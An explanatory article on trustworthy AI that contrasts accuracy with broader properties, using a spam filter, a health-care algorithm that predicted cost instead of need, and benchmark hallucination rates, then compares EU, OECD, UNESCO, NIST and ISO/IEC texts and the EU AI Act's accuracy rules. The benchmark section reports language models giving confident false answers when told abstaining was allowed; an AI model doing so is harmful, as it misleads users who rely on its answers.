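# Trustworthy AI: What the Principles Ask of AI Systems Beyond Accuracy

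## What makes an AI system trustworthy, and why is accuracy not enough?

Trustworthy AI is a policy agenda and the set of documents listing the properties an AI system and its makers should have before people rely on it. These properties usually include robustness (performance that holds up when conditions change or somebody attacks the system), fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Governments, standards bodies and expert groups have been writing such lists since 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an early example, has seven requirements and includes accuracy only as one item under technical robustness and safety.

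Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. It roughly measures what most people want to know when they ask whether a system is any good, which is how often it is right. But somebody has to decide what counts as correct and which cases to include. Even then, accuracy doesn't show what the errors are like.

### Trust, reliance and a spam filter

If a spam filter sorts 990 of 1,000 test messages correctly, its accuracy is 99%. The owner of a mailbox *relies* on the filter by acting on its output, for instance by never opening the junk folder. *Trust* is an attitude, in this case the owner's belief that nothing important is in that folder. Reliance and trust often go together, but an office worker who gets four hundred junk messages a day may distrust the filter and still rely on it because there is no time to check.

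*Trustworthiness* is different again, because it belongs to the filter and not to its user. It consists of the properties that make reliance justified. People can trust a bad filter and distrust a good one, so a survey of how users feel about a product is poor evidence of whether they ought to depend on it. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the sense in which one trusts a friend. The definition of trustworthiness as justified reliance leaves that open.)

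Suppose a second filter is also 99% accurate. The first filter's ten errors all let junk into the inbox, which the owner can delete in a few seconds. The second filter's ten errors all hide genuine mail, including a letter about a hospital appointment. The second filter does more harm, although both are equally accurate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that measurement should take into account that some failures do more harm than others. NIST treats validity and reliability, to which accuracy contributes, as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness, and it counts "accurate but opaque" systems among the undesirable ones.

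Turning a general wish about the filter into something a tester can check takes four steps, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing between them.

- A **principle** is a general statement of value: the filter should be fair.
- A **requirement** states what the system or its maker must do to honour the principle: genuine mail must get through equally well, whatever language it is in.
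- A **measure** is a procedure that assigns a number or grade to one property: the share of genuine messages that the filter hides, counted separately for each language on a test set.
- A **threshold** is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable: at most one hidden message in 1,000, in any language.

Each step requires a choice that the previous step does not settle. Fairness could also have meant fairness between large and small senders, and the threshold could have been one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. A filter can pass the final check without satisfying the original principle, for example because the test set contained no mail in Somali. NIST leaves the choice of both metrics and exact threshold values to human judgment.

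### Accurate about the wrong thing

A well-known case of a principle being lost when it was turned into a measurement comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Places are limited, so the software ranks patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind, typical of an approach that affects millions of patients.

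The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score at or above the 97th percentile put the patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score between the 55th and 96th percentiles flagged the patient for possible enrolment, depending on the doctor's input.

The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the actual health of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White (patient counts from Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). Among the patients whom the algorithm placed at very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the score tracked medical need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally sick.

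The cause was that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Cost is a plausible proxy for illness because sicker people tend to have higher medical bills, and it appeared effective by some measures of predictive accuracy. But Black patients in the United States have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are just as ill. At any given level of spending, Black patients were therefore sicker on average, and a programme that selected patients by predicted spending passed them over.

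To measure the effect of this bias, the team simulated a selection without it. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest of health-care research, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

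Those percentages are Black patients' share of the people selected, not the proportion of all Black patients who got help. The top 3% of the sample is only about 1,500 people, whereas 46.5% of the Black patients would be more than 2,800. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so an auditor who checked only whether the programme took a proportionate share of Black patients would have found them overrepresented. To see the bias, the auditor would have had to compare patients' health.

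This was also a failure of accuracy, because the algorithm predicted patients' costs accurately but not their medical needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper on the same case, credits the original study with showing that a more direct measure of need improves both accuracy and equity. But no accuracy figure could have revealed the mistake, because testers calculate accuracy against whatever target the developers have chosen. NIST adopts a technical definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". In this case, cost was accepted as the measure of a patient's health, so even a perfect predictor of cost would have had the same bias.

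### What a model does when it does not know

Accuracy leaves something out even for questions of plain fact, where the correct answer is seldom in dispute. A language model that lacks the answer can decline to give one or produce a false one. Accuracy scores both as a failure to answer correctly, but declining leads the reader to look elsewhere, while a false answer may mislead them.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures the difference with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's questions, which cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. Each question has one short, exact answer. The model has no search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, with the advice that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly.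 A second model grades every reply. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

From these grades the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

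The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. People usually read it as the model's tendency to guess, which slightly simplifies matters because the grading can't distinguish a guess from a falsehood the model learned in training. The grading does show that the model gave a wrong answer when it was explicitly allowed to give none.

The leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

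If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, they have the same accuracy. But if the first gives false answers to 59% of the remaining 40 questions and the second to 4%, the first gives about 24 false answers (0.59 × 40 = 23.6) and the second about 2 (0.04 × 40 = 1.6). Assuming neither model gives partial answers, more than a quarter of the answers a user reads from the first model are false, compared with about 3% from the second.

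Two AI systems can be equally accurate but differ in how often they give false answers. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave false answers to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%. Per hundred questions asked, that is roughly 39 false answers from Grok 4 and 49 from GPT-5.

A more accurate model can also give more false answers. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it gives about 12 false answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5 per hundred questions overall. If a false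 answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead, by 67 to 54. If a false answer does more than about three times as much harm, Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead. Equal weighting seems fine for a pub quiz but not for drug doses, and no benchmark can show which weighting fits a given use.

Scoring by accuracy alone also affects how developers build models. Jackson and colleagues argue that a ranking that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess has some chance of being right and an abstention has none. Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce guessing without making models less knowledgeable. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and noted that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

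A low rate of false answers doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore counts accuracy and the avoidance of false answers as separate components of its overall index, and has chosen to give accuracy twice as much weight, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Model, system, organisation

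The guessing rate is a property of a **model**, the trained program that turns an input into an output. People almost always rely on a **system**, which is the model together with its data sources, search tools, cut-offs, screens and the staff who work with it. A chatbot that looks facts up and shows its sources may pass on fewer falsehoods than its model's test results suggest. That improvement may not appear, though, because a model that poorly estimates what it knows can fail to use its tools when it needs them, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

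In the health-care case, the model predicted costs. The system also included the automatic cut-off at the 97th percentile and the doctors' decisions about patients below it. Two hospitals could run the same model with different cut-offs, or with doctors who have more or less time to review flagged cases, and only one hospital's system could be trustworthy.

Both depend on decisions made by an **organisation**, or more often several. A developer chooses cost as the thing to predict, and a health system decides to buy the product and use it to ration care. Some of the properties usually listed for trustworthy AI make sense only at the level of organisations. Accountability is the clearest example, because testing a model cannot establish who has to answer for a mistake. NIST accordingly ties accountability and transparency to an AI system's external setting as well as its internal workings,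 and observes that the developer of a system and the business that deploys it may see its trustworthiness differently.

So evidence gathered at one level doesn't establish trustworthiness at the next. A developer can truthfully report that its model predicts costs well, but the hospital still has to ask whether cost is what it wants to know. A patient whom the programme turns down also needs someone to appeal to.

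## What do the principle documents and standards ask for?

Most of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI comes from five sources: the OECD, UNESCO, NIST, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, and the standards organisations ISO and IEC, which publish jointly. Their texts are voluntary, although the EU later wrote several of the same demands into its AI Act. The texts overlap a great deal but use the same words for different things, so a claim that a product "meets the principles" means little unless the reader knows which text it refers to.

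### The European guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. In its April 2019 guidelines, the group said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. According to the Commission's summary, robustness is social as well as technical. The group gave advice only on ethics and robustness. It assumed compliance with the law and left the details to lawyers.

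The components rest on four principles, which the group derived from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means a system shouldn't manipulate or coerce the people who use it. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm. Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed among people, and includes a person's ability to contest a decision. Explicability means people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

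The principles lead to seven requirements: accountability; transparency; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety; societal and environmental well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The group split these into 23 smaller items, including accuracy. Under accuracy, the guidelines ask for more than a low error rate. They state that a system that can't avoid occasional errors should be able to indicate how likely they are. A language model that confidently gives a false answer when it could have abstained falls short of this, however high its accuracy.

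Under the human oversight requirement, the group described three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human *on the loop*, people take part in the design and then monitor the system as it runs. A human *in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system. For example, a radiologist who signs off every scan is in the loop, and a hospital director who can withdraw the software is in command. The group accepted that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

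The group's draft of December 2018, four months earlier, had two components (an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness), five principles and ten requirements. The Commission received more than 500 comments on it. The final version made lawfulness a separate component and dropped the principle of beneficence, or doing good. The group reduced the ten requirements to seven mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with "design for all", and human oversight with respect for autonomy. The only new heading was societal and environmental well-being, which included some of what beneficence had covered.

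A more contentious change concerned uses of AI that the group might have ruled out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had worked on a set of "red lines", including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, and that other members had pressed to remove the phrase. The published guidelines discuss these uses as "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result lukewarm and deliberately vague. The guidelines' one general stopping rule is that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between competing requirements. But developers still judge what is acceptable, which is roughly what Metzinger objected to.

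The guidelines came with an assessment list. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and for the organisations that deploy their systems. ALTAI breaks each requirement into things to consider, such as whether a low level of accuracy could have damaging consequences. It does not set a maximum error rate, and each organisation chooses its own measures and thresholds.

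### The OECD and UNESCO

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines. It was the first set of AI principles that governments agreed on together, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from it the following month. By its 2024 update, it had 47 adherents, including the European Union and several countries outside the OECD.

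The text is short, with five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and the labour market. The principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Accuracy has no heading of its own, and the closest requirement is that systems "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The text gives no numerical threshold, so others have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for each use.

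The 2024 revision kept the five principles but changed their contents. Governments renamed the second principle from "human-centred values and fairness" to a title that mentions the rule of law, fairness and privacy. They also added misinformation that AI amplifies and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The most practical addition, under safety, is that people should be able to override a system, repair it or take it out of service if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The drafters had mainly prediction and recommendation systems in mind in 2019, but by 2024 they were writing for systems that produce text and images and can act on a user's behalf.

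UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by its 193 member states in November 2021, is much longer and covers more ground. It sets out four values, including human dignity and the flourishing of ecosystems, followed by ten principles and eleven policy areas, from health to culture. Two of the ten principles, public awareness and adaptive governance, are tasks for governments, the text's main audience, rather than properties that software could have.

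UNESCO was also more willing than the European group to rule out some uses of AI. The Recommendation states that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to them. Its first principle, proportionality, covers whether AI is a suitable method for the job, a question largely missing from the other lists. For example, a town that wants to know which streets flood could train a model on satellite images or ask the residents, and robustness tests of the model would not show which method was better.

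### NIST's framework

NIST released its framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any kind. *AI RMF 1.0* sets out four functions for organisations to carry out: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies throughout an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. The framework separately lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that organisations should aim for. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

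NIST's diagram of the characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside them because it relates to all of them. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost shows why both terms are needed. It wasn't a valid way to find the sickest patients, but it could have reliably repeated the same mistake for years.

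NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so averaging scores can mislead. Suppose an assessor marks a system out of ten on each characteristic and gives it 9 on six of them and 2 on privacy. The average is 8, but the system scores only 2 if its weakest characteristic sets the limit. NIST adds that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting, so the assessor may first have to decide whether privacy matters for this use, and the framework has no formula for that decision. Privacy plainly matters for a model that reads medical notes, but perhaps not for one that predicts when a pump will fail.

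The NIST framework also has no formula for trade-offs between characteristics. NIST gives the example of sparse data, where techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect how fairly it treats people. An analysis can show that the trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. NIST asks only that organisations resolve it openly and be able to justify what they did. This is honest, but it means that two organisations can follow the framework with equal care and release systems that treat people quite differently.

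### What has changed in the United States

Version 1.0 is due to be replaced. In July 2025 the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan*, told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The chapter on the seven characteristics has little to remove, since it mentions neither misinformation nor climate change and uses the word "equity" only once, in explaining what fairness includes. The instruction is more relevant to a companion document, a profile for generative AI that NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates to July 2024. Its twelve listed risks include environmental impacts and damage to the integrity of information.

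An executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", then directed agencies to adopt a new term, "super intelligence" or "SI", which replaces "AI" in official usage. NIST has been rewriting its communications to match. In philosophy and AI research, superintelligence usually means a machine that far exceeds human ability, but the official term also covers systems that don't. NIST's computing laboratory now says it has more than 40 years of expertise in SI-related research, and a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) applies the term to credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

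On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment and described it as the successor to version 1.0. The graphic accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions as before: govern, map, measure and manage. The list of characteristics may still differ, because an organisation could apply these functions to almost any set of properties. The draft could also change after public comment. Version 1.0 is therefore still the right text to compare with the other documents, which all date from the same few years.

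The United States has also changed its international commitments. It signed up to the OECD principles in 2019. It was not a member of UNESCO when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021, but it rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### How ISO and IEC define trustworthiness

The engineering texts start by defining trustworthiness. ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), a survey of trustworthiness in AI, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the standard on AI terms and concepts, and ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness for technology in general, use nearly the same words. Notes to the definition give examples of relevant characteristics, such as reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and transparency, which vary by context.

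"Verifiable" is the most useful word in the definition because it excludes a system that happens to behave well but that nobody can check. "Expectations" is weaker, since a poor product can meet every expectation of a buyer who expects little, and it would be odd to call that product trustworthy. Whether a system meets the definition also depends largely on who counts as a stakeholder. In the health-care case, an insurer that expected good forecasts of cost verifiably got them. But ISO and IEC count everyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder, and the patients presumably expected the programme to select people by need. On that reading the algorithm failed, though the definition has no rule for conflicts between different groups' expectations.

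None of these documents grades AI systems. TR 24028 explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. The 22989 standard explains terms. NIST took several of its own definitions from TS 5723.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) goes further by defining a *quality model*, a tree that divides a product's quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics for testers to examine. It adapts an older software standard, ISO/IEC 25010, whose tree has branches such as reliability, usability and security. A spam filter can illustrate most of the additions for AI.

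- *Functional adaptability* is how well the filter learns from new data, such as the owner's corrections, and uses it in later predictions.
- *Robustness* is how well it stays correct when conditions change, for instance when senders start to misspell the words it looks for.
- *User controllability* is whether the owner of the mailbox can step in in time, say by releasing a hidden message.
- *Intervenability* is whether the operator, here the mail company, can step in to prevent harm. ISO and IEC file it under security.
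- *Transparency* is whether the people concerned get suitable information about the filter.
- *Societal and ethical risk mitigation* is how far the filter reduces risks to society.

The standard also changes how testers should interpret functional correctness, an existing entry. A wrong sum from ordinary software is a bug, but a system that learned from data will make some errors even when it was built without mistakes. Testers therefore have to measure how often it is wrong instead of reporting each error as a defect.

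The last item in the list is unusually broad. It includes fairness, accountability, privacy and human control, so this one item in the engineers' model covers most of what the European group divided into seven requirements. The model gives much more detail on qualities that software engineering already had measures for than on those it did not.

### The texts side by side

The table gives the heading under which each text places a demand. If a text has no such heading, the cell shows where else the demand appears.

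| Demand | EU expert group (2019) | OECD (2024 version) | UNESCO (2021) | NIST 1.0 (2023) | ISO/IEC 22989 and 25059 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of technical robustness and safety | No heading; systems should "function appropriately" | No heading | Part of valid and reliable | Functional correctness |
| Robustness, safety, security | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security; proportionality and do no harm | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Robustness; reliability; resilience |
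| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Bias and fairness; part of societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of human rights and democratic values | Right to privacy, and data protection | Privacy-enhanced | An example in the notes on trustworthiness |
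| Transparency and explanation | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; explainability |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Part of human rights; override under safety | Human oversight and determination | No heading; human intervention under validity and safety | Controllability; intervenability |
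| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountable and transparent | An example in the notes on trustworthiness |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability | No heading; environment appears in the definition of safety | Societal and ethical risk mitigation |

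Robustness, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight appear in every column, although NIST gives human oversight no heading of its own. The columns differ most in the bottom row, where the three texts from political bodies include effects on society and the environment in trustworthiness, while NIST mostly leaves them out. No row covers whether the system itself can recognise a moral problem.

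*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, found early agreement among 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. The documents mentioned eleven ethical principles in all. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

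These counts are weaker evidence of worldwide agreement on five values than they would be if the lists had been written independently. The bodies that write such lists read one another's drafts and share experts, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and ISO/IEC texts. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also noted that wealthier countries had produced most of the documents, and that Africa and South and Central America were hardly represented. UNESCO's vote two years later partly addressed that gap by including governments from every region, but they voted on a text whose main headings already existed.

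The study also found that the 84 documents gave substantially different accounts of what a principle means, why it is important, whom it should bind and how to put it into practice. A count of mentions doesn't show these differences, but they matter more to anyone who has to apply the principles.

### Same word, different demand

TS 5723, in the wording that NIST adopts, defines *robustness* as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The 22989 standard instead uses "any circumstances". A tester can list and check a variety of circumstances but not all of them, so the second definition describes an ideal that no test could show a system meets.

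Both definitions concern how well a system maintains its performance, not how good that performance was to begin with. If one spam filter's accuracy falls from 99% to 90% when senders change their tactics, and another's stays at 80%, the second is more robust by these definitions but less accurate both before and after the change. It would probably do badly on "technical robustness" under the European guidelines, because that heading includes accuracy. NIST treats robustness and accuracy separately and warns that they can be in tension.

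Definitions of *transparency* vary even more. NIST uses the term for information about what happened in a system. It uses *explainability* for how the system reached a decision, and *interpretability* for why it did so and what the result means for the user. The European group included explanation in transparency, along with traceable records and a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Its summary applies the requirement to business models too. The maker of the health-care algorithm could therefore have published a full account of its data and design and called the product transparent in NIST's sense. A patient who received a score without a reason would still have had grounds for complaint under the European guidelines, which call for explanations suited to the person concerned.

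NIST explicitly says that *fairness* is more than the absence of statistical bias, though equating the two is the most common mistake. A system can make balanced predictions across groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities or inaccessible to people without a good internet connection. The European requirement likewise has three parts: avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, and the participation of the people affected. The group's principles treat the right to contest a decision as part of fairness, but its requirements put it under accountability. Testing a model for bias is worthwhile, but it covers perhaps a third of what the European text means by fairness.

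### Which demands fall on the system and which on its makers

*NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that NIST's first draft sorted the items on its list into three types and that the second draft dropped the division. The first draft classed accuracy and robustness as technical characteristics, privacy and explainability as socio-technical characteristics, and fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles. The final framework calls all seven of its characteristics socio-technical because each depends on people's choices about data, design and use.

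There was a good reason to drop the division, since even accuracy depends on what somebody decided to count as correct. But the old scheme reflected a practical difference in how the requirements can be checked. A tester with only the finished system can learn a fair amount about its accuracy, its behaviour under attack and its error rates for different groups. Somebody has to check contracts and records and talk to staff to learn who has the authority to switch it off, or whether the developer had a right to the training data.

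Several headings include demands on both the system and the organisation. Privacy, for example, covers both whether a model reveals personal details from its training data and whether a company's staff can browse the customer database. The 22989 standard defines transparency twice, once for a system and once for an organisation. To meet the European requirement of human oversight, the system needs a control that works, and the organisation needs a person with the time, knowledge and standing to use it.

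The grammatical subject of each OECD principle roughly shows who or what must meet it. In "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe", the subject is the system. In the principles on rights, transparency and accountability, it is "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI. Most of the OECD's demands fall on AI actors, and a firm could meet many of them without changing its code, by publishing what it knows, answering complaints and putting a named person in charge.

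## Which demands are legally binding, and what does a certificate show?

The OECD's principles and the European expert group's guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, made some of the same demands binding. Article 1 lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's aims, along with a working single market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines. But recitals only explain the reasons for a law, and this one describes the seven as "non-binding" and says developers should build them into AI models "when possible". A regulator can fine a company only for breaching the articles, which are narrower than the guidelines.

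### From guidelines to articles

The Act's requirements depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that generate nude images of people without their consent. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. At the third level, the main duty is openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no duties on most other software, including spam filters.

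The Act is stricter on social scoring than the guidelines, which had only called it a critical concern. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, another of the red lines Metzinger wanted.

The detailed requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. If a European public health service used an algorithm like the American health-care one to select patients, the algorithm would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. The table shows where each of the seven requirements from 2019 ended up.

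| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Binding duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Controls that let a person interpret, override or stop the system (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data suited to the purpose (Article 10); data protection law applies separately |
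| Transparency | Technical documentation (Article 11); automatic logs (Article 12); instructions for the organisations that use the system (Article 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10); accessibility for people with disabilities (Article 16) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No article of its own |
| Accountability | A quality management system (Article 17); fines (Article 99) |

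Article 9 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. The provider must also reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable. The law therefore requires the provider to set a threshold but does not specify its value.

Article 10 directly addresses the mistake in the health-care case. It requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The vendor would have had to state that it was using cost to represent illness, and an inspector could then have questioned that choice. However, a provider can still record a bad assumption and keep it.

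Article 95 leaves the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. These can cover energy use, inclusive design and anything else in the 2019 guidelines that the binding articles omit. Providers of systems that are not high-risk can also choose to commit to the high-risk requirements.

### Article 15 and the word "appropriate"

Article 15 of the law covers accuracy itself. Its five paragraphs, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, set no numerical threshold for accuracy.

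The first paragraph requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act does not define "appropriate", and a one-sentence definition would be hard to write because the same article applies to both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

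The third paragraph is the most concrete. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the "relevant" metrics in the instructions for use, but the word "relevant" leaves room for choice. If two language models are equally accurate but one gives far more false answers, both providers could truthfully declare the same accuracy figure. A buyer would learn of the difference only if the provider, or someone with authority over it, considered the rate of false answers relevant.

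The fourth paragraph covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backups. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops. For example, a benefits office might use a model to choose which districts to inspect for fraud. Inspectors find more fraud where they look more often, and if their findings go back into the training data, the model will select the same districts again.

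The fifth paragraph covers attacks, such as tampering with the training data or a ready-made component, crafting inputs that cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information. Engineers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets both terms as resilience against disruptions to performance. Neither paragraph states how much disruption a system must withstand.

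### How a technical standard acquires legal force

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislators write "essential requirements" in general terms and leave the technical details to standards organisations. For AI, the procedure has five steps.

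1. Legislators set a requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write a standard for it.
3. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If the standard reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
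5. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirement.

Lawyers call the last step a *presumption of conformity*. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, it holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so following a standard on accuracy is no defence against a complaint about human oversight. A provider may show compliance without following the standard, but it then has to persuade an authority that its own method is good enough, and few companies will want to do that when a standard is available.

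Suppose a standard allowed software that sorts job applications to reject at most 5% of qualified applicants in a specified test. (No such rule exists.) A company whose software rejected 4% would be presumed to comply. An authority that considered 4% too high would have to overturn that presumption or object to the standard itself. In practice, "appropriate" would mean at most 5%, a limit that no legislator had voted on.

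The Commission does have some control over the result. By its own account, seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can refuse to cite a standard that does not match the law. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference. Under *Article 41* of the AI Act, it can also adopt "common specifications" in certain cases, such as when the standards organisations fail to deliver. But the officials have no vote in the committee, and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The choice between 5% and 3% would usually count as technical content, although it is also a judgment about how many people may lose a fair chance at a job.

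### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC have not yet made most of these choices. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the two organisations missed two deadlines for the standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025. In 2024, the Commission's research centre, the JRC, reported that the committees found it hard to agree on which documents to write and what each should cover.

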